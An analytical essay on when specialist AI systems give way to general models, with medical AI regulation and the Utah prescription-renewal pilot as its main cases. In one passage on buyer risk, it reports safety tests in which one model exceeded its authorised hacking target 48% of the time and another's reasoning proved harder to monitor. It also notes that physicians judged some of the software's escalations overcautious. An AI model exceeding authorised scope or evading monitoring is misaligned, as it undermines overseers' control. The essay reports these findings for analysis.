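Chess engines are much harder to replace. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models held in August 2025 by Kaggle, Google's data-science site. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1200, typical of a casual club player. The chess engine Stockfish is rated above 3500 on engine rating lists. The two scales don't match exactly, but the gap is far larger than 800 points, at which the weaker player would be expected to score only about one point in a hundred games under the standard rating formula.

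General models have improved greatly since then, but a stronger one would still be an expensive way to play chess. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens. If it used 10,000 tokens to think about each move, a 40-move game would cost $20. Stockfish is free, runs on a phone and examines millions of positions a second. A general model can run Stockfish to find a good move.

In weather forecasting, the form of the data is an even stronger barrier. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, covers the world with a grid of about a million points and tracks 227 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights, so one snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 236 million numbers. GraphCast takes two snapshots six hours apart, predicts the next one and repeats this 40 times to make a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. A language model writing out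 the same forecast at one token per number would produce 9.4 billion tokens, which would cost about $470,000 at Astra's price, and there is no evidence that the forecast would be any good.

GraphCast did threaten an older kind of specialist, the physics simulations that run on supercomputers. It beat the leading one on about 90% of the measures in DeepMind's comparison. The European weather centre that runs that simulation has also operated its own AI model since February 2025. One narrow system can thus displace another without raising the concerns about breadth that a general model would.

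Protein structure prediction is more like weather forecasting than mathematics. A sequence of amino acids is easy to write as text, but the answer consists of precise coordinates for thousands of atoms. WinBuzzer's *GPT-Rosalind* describes OpenAI's model of that name, built for biologists, as a layer for planning and reasoning, not a substitute for AlphaFold.

The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) show how far such a model can still fall short on specialist tasks. In one test, the model had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to tightly. OpenAI compared it with Ledidi, a simple and free specialist method, and counted beating Ledidi 80% of the time as significant ability. GPT-Rosalind scored 13.64%. In another test, it received five similar proteins, with AlphaFold 2's predictions for each, and had to identify which ones attached to a target.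 Only one did, but the model wasn't told that. It succeeded within four attempts on 3.13% of the problems. Picking one protein at random each time would have succeeded on 59%, so the model probably accepted several proteins, or none, in most attempts. The test did not measure structure prediction, and AlphaFold 2's confidence scores couldn't separate the proteins either.

### What protects a specialist

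These cases suggest that working with an unusual type of data best protects a specialist from replacement. Language models are built to write text, which includes proofs but not atmospheric states. Low cost and speed also help, especially when users need millions of answers or need each one immediately. The rule-based geometry solver took under 20 seconds on each of the 2024 and 2025 IMO geometry problems, which leaves a general model little room to be faster.

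Answers that are easy to check can favor either a specialist or a general model. People can trust a specialist without reviewing every answer, as when they compare a weather model's forecasts with the next day's weather. But easy checking also makes an unreliable general model useful. If a model writes 100 proofs and 99 are wrong, Lean quickly identifies the correct one. Lean provided the training signal for AlphaProof and later let general models do the same work without AlphaProof.

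### GPT-Rosalind, a specialist made from a general model

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026, by training a general model further. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that GPT-Rosalind outperformed GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as finding papers and designing DNA experiments.

GPT-Rosalind's best-known result comes from BixBench, which tests whether an AI agent can analyse biological data. According to *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), some tasks require the agent to reproduce analyses from published studies, and others to construct a new analysis from the data. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that GPT-Rosalind answered 75.1% of the questions correctly on its first attempt, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4.

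That is a very small margin. BixBench had nearly 300 questions when its creators introduced it, so 1.9 percentage points amounts to about six questions. With a score near 75% on 300 questions, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

The uncertainty in the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, is about 3.5 points, almost twice the observed gap. GPT-5.4 could easily have come out ahead on a fresh set of questions. The result is consistent with a slight improvement or with none, and it doesn't show that biologists need a separate model for this kind of analysis.

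In June OpenAI released an update, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it had trained from GPT-5.5. The gains over the parent model were again modest, though larger on practical laboratory questions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| MedChemBench | Designing and improving drug molecules | 27.5% | 25.1% |
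| LifeSciBench | Research tasks from working scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| LabWorkBench | How changes to a lab procedure affect its result | 63.2% | 55.8% |

OpenAI designed all four tests. Part of the benefit was efficiency. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that the specialist used 31% fewer tokens on GeneBench.

The next general model soon eroded this lead. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 49.3% on MedChemBench, well above the specialist's June score, and 60.3% on LifeSciBench, slightly below the specialist's. The tests may have changed since June, so the comparison is rough. But a company that makes specialists this way has to retrain them every time it releases a better general model, or its customers will switch. OpenAI seems to accept this, and has promised eligible customers each new Rosalind model as it comes out.

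OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions, which its ordinary models sometimes refuse, and instead controls who may use it. For some laboratories, getting those answers may matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

GPT-Rosalind is trained and marketed as a specialist, but it isn't narrow. OpenAI says its abilities outside biology are comparable to GPT-5.5's. It can write software and use tools, and tests for this kind of model increasingly require it to act for longer. *BixBench3* (2026) gives agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asks them to do each study's computational work from start to finish.

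### When a company keeps, attaches or retires a specialist

A company with a specialist can keep it as a separate product, attach it to a general assistant or retire it. Suppose customers make *N* queries a year, the specialist costs *s* per query and a general model costs *g*. Let *v* be the extra value of the specialist's better answer, and *U* the yearly cost of maintaining the specialist. It is worth maintaining if

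*N* × (*g* − *s* + *v*) > *U*.

Suppose a specialist model costs $300,000 a year to maintain and answers 10 million queries a year at 0.1 cents each, while a general model gives equally good answers at 5 cents each. The specialist saves $490,000 a year in computing, which is more than it costs to maintain, so the company keeps it. If computing costs fall fourfold in a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the saving drops to about $122,000 and the company should retire the specialist, even though it is still 50 times cheaper per query. But if each of the specialist's answers is worth 3 cents more than the general model's, the specialist is still worth about $420,000 a year before maintenance, and the company should keep it. A specialist's cost advantage therefore tends to shrink as computing gets cheaper, but it keeps its accuracy advantage until a general model catches up.

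Whether to attach a specialist model to a general assistant depends on how people use the model's answers. A weather service that needs the same forecast every six hours gains nothing from an assistant that decides when to run the model, so it can keep the model separate. A biochemist redesigning an enzyme needs hundreds of predictions, each depending on the last, so attaching the model is more attractive. The assistant must also be able to supply the right input and interpret the output. A company can also keep a specialist and attach it to an assistant, as Google has with AlphaFold.

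Developers are likely to retire a specialist system when a general model handles the same kind of data, its answers are good enough, and the specialist gets too few queries to pay for a separate team. Olympiad mathematics met all of these conditions by 2025. The economics are different for free software such as Stockfish, because volunteers do much of the maintenance and users can keep their copies even if the project ends. Regulation can also delay retirement, as in medical diagnosis, where a general model needs approval before it can replace the specialist.

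### What the buyer gets instead

Retiring a specialist removes the narrow model altogether, whereas attaching it to an agent keeps it as part of a broader system. AlphaProof can only propose steps in Lean, so a bad output only wastes some computing time. A mathematician who uses GPT-6 Astra for the same proofs gets a model that OpenAI advertises for filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software. The model also reached "Critical", the higher of two risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, for its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The public version refuses the most dangerous requests to do this, a safeguard that a theorem prover never needed.

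Buyers can remove some of a general model's ability to act. A university could run Astra without tools, so that it only returned text, making it as advisory as AlphaProof. But somebody can reverse that setting in a few minutes by connecting an email account or a web browser, whereas no setting would enable AlphaProof to send an email.

The buyer also has more to check. A mathematics department can learn most of what it needs to know about AlphaProof from tests on old Olympiad problems, but it can learn very little from them about what Astra would do with access to its computers. For that, it has to rely largely on the developer's tests, whose results are mixed. When OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was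 harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Neither finding would matter to a department that only wanted proofs if it could still get them from a specialist system.

Returning to a specialist may be difficult. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups, so if DeepMind stopped maintaining it, few others could build a replacement. The prospects are better in geometry, where a solver with simple rules for adding points outperformed the original AlphaGeometry. Where a good specialist is that easy to build, buyers who want a narrow system can still have one after the large companies have switched to general models.

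## Diagnostic systems under medical regulation

A hospital is less free to replace diagnostic software with a general model than a mathematics department is to replace a theorem prover, because regulators approve each medical product for an intended use, the purpose its maker declares and may legally sell it for. The intended use usually names a type of input, a condition and a type of user, so it can keep a product narrow and advisory even when the model inside could do more. Regulators have mostly kept a doctor involved so far, but they have let the software grow broader, and one American state has begun to let it prescribe.

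### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program that looks for signs of breast cancer. Scans that Transpara rated low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist, and high-risk scans went to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

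Transpara therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan. At least one radiologist read every scan, and radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

The detection rates in the first row of the results table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the rest come from Gommers and colleagues.

| Measure | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
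| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and they did. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Detecting more cancers doesn't always help patients, since some tumours would never have harmed them, but the expert panel points out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real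 benefit.

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. If one radiologist reads every scan and a second reads a share *h* of them, the number of readings falls by (1 − *h*)/2 compared with double reading, so a 44% saving implies that roughly 12% of scans were read twice. The saving cannot exceed 50% while a person reads every scan. The Swedish arrangement is already close to that limit, so any further large saving would have to come from scans that no radiologist reads.

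### Better than which experts?

The trial compared radiologists who had software with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that the software alone outperforms a radiologist. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, covers direct comparisons. Many of these comparisons use AUC, the probability that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In studies where radiologists read a selected set of mammograms, the AI systems averaged 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. But when researchers compared AI with the original readings of mammograms from consecutive women in screening programmes, the two did about equally well.

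The second comparison is the better guide to how a system would perform in a clinic, because selected sets usually contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and a radiologist's mistakes in a study harm no patient. Another system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists without seeing the women's earlier mammograms. That is better than a typical specialist, but well short of the 100% that Morris and colleagues require for "superhuman".

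Reading scans is also the part of diagnosis where the evidence that AI helps is strongest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks, in which software flags something in an image or during a procedure, from open-ended reasoning about a patient. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both studied in randomised trials.

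### From one finding to fourteen

Triage software reorders a radiologist's queue so that urgent scans come first. Such products have often looked for a single condition, such as bleeding in the brain. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Aidoc product that covers 14 findings on abdominal CT scans, 11 of them new (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc*). The product runs on CARE, Aidoc's foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Aidoc reports average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98% for the 11 new findings.

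These figures are high, but false alarms add up as the software checks for more conditions. If it falsely flags each condition in 2% of patients who don't have it, and the errors are independent, about 20% of patients with none of the 11 conditions will trigger at least one alert (1 − 0.98¹¹). The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of its alerts that are false. Suppose 1% of scans show a particular condition. Among 10,000 scans, the software would catch 97 of the 100 real cases and raise 198 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alerts for that condition would be wrong. This is tolerable in triage, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and a false alarm only moves a scan up the queue. The same error rates would be much harder to accept in a product that made the diagnosis.

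Aidoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company doesn't usually have to show that patients do better. Each cleared product can serve as the comparison for a later one, so a company can broaden its software in steps that each look modest. As Aidoc expanded from a few findings to 14, the radiologist's authority stayed the same.

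Aidoc also plans to have its software draft radiologists' reports. A report describes everything of note on a scan, so drafting one requires much more breadth than checking for 14 conditions. Radiologists would also go from reading scans that the software has flagged to correcting reports that it has drafted. They would still sign the reports, and the product would still be advisory.

### General models as diagnosticians

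General models, by contrast, have entered medicine with broad abilities first and regulatory approval later, if at all. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (2025) is a scaffold that makes a general model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for mistakes.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few lines about the patient. The system then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, and a second model with access to the full case supplied the answers and test results. Another model compared the system's final diagnosis with the published one.

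With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases. Twenty-one British and American doctors who attempted some of the same cases averaged 20%. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO solved 80%, with tests costing an average of $2,397 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. o3 alone solved 78.6%, at $7,850 per case. The general model therefore supplied most of the accuracy, and the scaffold mainly reduced the cost of testing.

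The doctors were at a serious disadvantage because the researchers barred them from using search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, all of which a doctor would turn to for a baffling case. Most of them were also generalists, whereas the journal picks cases that often need a specialist. And every patient in the set had something unusual, so the test couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would send a healthy person for expensive scans. The result is good evidence that a general model can beat unaided generalists on published puzzles, but weak evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary clinic.

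Consumers already ask chatbots about their health without waiting for better evidence. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health each week. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT Health, then ask it to explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment. Anthropic added similar connections to Claude in the same month. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is designed to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That wording matters legally because American medical device law depends heavily on what a company intends its product to do.

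### The American test for decision support

Software that a company intends for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in the United States, and the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
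- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or recommends one.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the company does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is close to Karnofsky's description of a tool. For example, a program that recommends a lower dose of a drug could display the patient's kidney function and the guideline it applied, so that a doctor could work out the dose independently. A language model can produce reasons for any recommendation, but they may not be what led to it. The condition also requires only that professionals be able to check a recommendation, and doctors who come to trust the software may stop checking.

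The first condition rules out Transpara and Aidoc's product, however well their results are explained, but a general model that reads a patient's written notes and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor might qualify. So American law can be stricter with a narrow system that checks an image for one disease than with a broad one that considers every disease from text. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor can check a written argument more easily than a score that a network computed from pixels. But it also lets companies sell general text models sooner, which adds to the commercial pressure to build broad systems.

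The FDA's 2022 guidance generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In the January 2026 version, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This can save a doctor from reading a list padded with bad choices, but it also means the doctor only has to accept an answer rather than choose one.

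The guidance changed much less for consumer products. The exemption covers software for professionals, and the FDA says its existing device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device. It is harder to tell when a general assistant meets that definition. A company can say that its assistant isn't intended for diagnosis while millions of people upload their blood tests and ask what is wrong with them. The FDA can consider advertising and other evidence of the company's intent, as well as its disclaimers, but the guidance doesn't draw a clear line between explaining a result and diagnosing a disease.

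### A narrow system that gives the result itself

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that makes a diagnosis without a doctor. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. A worker in a general practice takes the photographs, and the program tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to come back for another test in 12 months, without a specialist looking at the photographs first.

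IDx-DR's maker had to set accuracy targets before the trial, which included 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care clinics. The program identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. The trial showed that IDx-DR was accurate enough to be useful in clinics without specialists. It didn't show that the program was better than specialists, because specialists at an independent reading centre provided the diagnoses it was scored against.

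This is the reverse of the Swedish arrangement. IDx-DR is about as narrow as a diagnostic system can be, but a patient may go a year without seeing an eye doctor because of its negative result. Its narrowness made it easier for regulators to grant it that authority. Because the program checks one kind of photograph for one disease and has two possible outputs, a trial of 900 people could cover most of what it would ever do. A trial of that size would provide very little evidence about a general assistant.

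### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software renews prescriptions. Its developer, Doctronic, already ran a general health chatbot that had handled more than 14 million conversations. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspends the state's enforcement of certain professional licensing rules for 12 months, provided that the company keeps to an agreed procedure:

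1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the label or pill bottle.
2. The software matches the name and the drug, then looks up the latest prescription on Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

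What happens to a recommended renewal depends on how many patients have already used the system:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of renewals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

A single change in timing between the first two phases turns an advisory product into an agent. The software uses the same questions and guidelines in both phases, but in phase 2 a patient can collect the medicine before a physician has seen the case. The pharmacist knows that the renewal came from an AI system and can still send it to a physician.

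The schedule's patient numbers are small for detecting rare harms. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.24%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of people might use the system in its first year. A rate of 0.24% among 20,000 patients would mean 48 serious errors.

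Limits on the drugs are meant to keep any errors mild. The system can renew about 190 common medicines, but it can't start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Injections and short courses of antibiotics are also excluded, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The Office wrote that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the original list was evidently less cautious than that. In the same memorandum, the Office proposed that patients on three blood-thinning drugs should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that the company should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

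The system may also lack information that a patient's usual doctor would have. Surescripts can show that someone collected a drug, but it won't reliably show that their kidneys have since got worse. The Office argued that busy clinics, telehealth companies and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with no more information than this. That comparison is fair if the alternative is no medicine. The Office also admitted that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, without requiring either.

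### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes Utah's data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

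Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure of 97%. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician had accepted. Doctronic's proposal to the state includes a third figure, 99.2%, which comes from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals in Utah.

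For 1,000 requests, the state's percentages imply 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would want more information about 65 of them, and about 22 would get neither physician's approval. In phase 1, somebody can resolve those cases before the patient gets the drug, but in phase 2 all 720 renewals would already have gone to the pharmacy.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the software was wrong. *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by Utah's AI office to the medical board, reported that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the software didn't ask about it, the software and the physician could agree on the wrong answer. The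 state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Utah set a stricter standard for its second pilot, in which Legion renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's schedule lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic would fail Legion's standard at either 91% or 97% agreement. But if physicians disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with Doctronic's software, a 99% target may be attainable only with very easy cases or very deferential reviewers. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly asks companies to report disagreement between the AI and physicians alongside a measured rate of disagreement among physicians.

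About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence that patients were better off, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state planned to measure most benefits in the later phases.

### Who pays for a bad renewal

Utah's agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue. But in its public terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which leaves almost no liability for a free or cheap service.

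The Office proposed in May that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The state's later presentation lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. This correction is useful, though it came four months after the launch. It is probably a more durable safeguard than the review schedule, because it still applies after physicians stop checking most renewals.

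Doctors objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in an April letter that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It complained that the state had not consulted it and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, which addressed the concern about phase 1 but not about what would follow. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), some members had declined to sign the letter, but in May they voted unanimously to put it on the record and to meet with the AI office about how to regulate such pilots. The American College of Physicians also asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective.

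### What regulation has held back and what it has let through

Regulation has been most effective at tying image-reading software to a stated purpose. Aidoc needed clearance before it could sell its triage product for 11 more conditions, even though a single foundation model covered all of them. In the United States, a company that wanted to sell mammogram readings made without a radiologist would likewise need a new authorisation, with evidence for that use. This gives doctors and regulators a definite point at which to ask whether the software is ready.

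Utah's rules have slowed the move from advice to action. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, so the founders' forecast of tens of thousands of patients looked far off. Chief executive Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the software was "still doing all the work", but physicians approved the results. The contract's threshold and the public criticism probably both contributed to the delay, and the available evidence does not separate their effects.

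But Utah also shows how easily a government can remove a barrier. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The exemption for decision support would be hard to apply after phase 1, because no professional reviews a recommendation before it takes effect. IDx-DR had to meet accuracy targets in a trial of 900 people before it could screen for one disease, whereas Doctronic's system can start renewing about 190 drugs without prior approval once physicians paid by the company have reviewed 250 patients.

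There is a reasonable case for the looser approach. In the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, health-law scholar Mello (2026) argues that the pilot deserves serious analysis because many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Missing a renewal can also be dangerous. But Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders already hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, for low-risk problems, and Pavelle wants to add some diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company could also "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary escalations, but the system could also approve some renewals it should have escalated.

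Utah's AI office told the medical board that it had about 40 proposals for new pilots to evaluate. One long-term model the office is considering would license AI much as states license physicians, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement. Such a licence could clarify duties and let regulators withdraw permission from a bad system. But a physician's licence covers the practice of medicine in general. If an AI licence worked the same way, a company could add drugs and conditions without returning to the regulator for each one, and the product's intended use would no longer keep it narrow.

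## When human review becomes a formality

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician must approve every renewal before the patient can collect the drug. Most medical AI products also leave the final decision to a professional. But if reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it, as a laboratory's staff might do with DNA orders, the software is in effect making the decisions.

### How advice turns into a decision

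Suppose a model writes reports that are right 98% of the time, and a person has to approve each one. A proper check takes 10 minutes and a skim takes 1. A reviewer who skims and approves every report will be right 98% of the time, and may never hear about the other 2%. A careful colleague gets through a tenth as many reports, with results that look almost the same.

The manager notices that reviewers rarely reject a report and sets a quota of 200 a day. In eight hours, a reviewer can properly check at most 31 of them and has to skim the rest. About four of the 200 contain an error. If those four don't stand out in a skim, the proper checks will catch fewer than one a day on average, so even a conscientious reviewer can no longer do the job. Reviewers have also stopped writing reports themselves, so they gradually lose the experience that would help them spot a bad one.

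Nobody in this example chose to put the software in charge, and the change is hard to undo once a company has planned its staffing around it. A hospital that cut its radiology staff to match the 44% reduction in reading workload in the Swedish trial couldn't quickly return to double reading if the software got worse.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. It can affect people who are still very good at the task. Deskilling means becoming worse at doing the task unaided. Switching off the software removes automation bias immediately, but it leaves a deskilled person with no help.

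### Wrong advice in controlled studies

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from a fictitious AI product that they believed was real. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but even they misrated most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

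The experiment shows that experts will follow bad advice about an image they can see for themselves. It can't show how often they do this at work, because no patient depended on the ratings and a real product would make far fewer errors. If errors are rare, the software can still be useful overall. Suppose wrong advice lowers a very experienced reader's accuracy by 37 percentage points, as it did here, but the software is wrong in only 2% of cases. Accuracy over all cases would fall by about 0.7 points, and a small improvement on the other 98% would outweigh that. So radiologists in the Swedish trial could have found more cancers with AI even if they had some automation bias.

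A missing alert can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it is still a warning for any system in which software directs people's attention.

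Training may not solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions on six cases. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

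When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. But a flaw in a widely used program can mislead thousands of doctors in the same way, rather than the few a mistaken colleague would affect.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial of 50 physicians working on difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that ease of checking may matter. A radiologist can quickly look at the spot a program has marked on a scan, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this untested explanation is right, human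 review will be a weaker safeguard for a general assistant than for a narrow image reader.

### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

The main evidence that AI erodes medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and detection software marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software came into routine use with those performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

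The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so something other than skill may have changed. For example, if doctors preferred to use the new software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The odds ratios in the table compare unaided detection after exposure with unaided detection before it, and a value below 1 means detection fell. The Polish study adjusted its ratio for other factors, whereas the Norwegian ratios account only for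 differences between the doctors.

| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Second unaided period | While the software was in routine use | After its removal | After its removal |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
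| Unaided detection after | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when their unaided detection fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. That would do little to help a reviewer of AI output, who has to exercise independent judgement while using the software every day, as in Poland.

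The experienced Norwegian doctors had probably also not come to depend on the software, since it didn't measurably improve their detection even while it was on. The confidence interval for their results is also wide enough to include a modest loss of skill.

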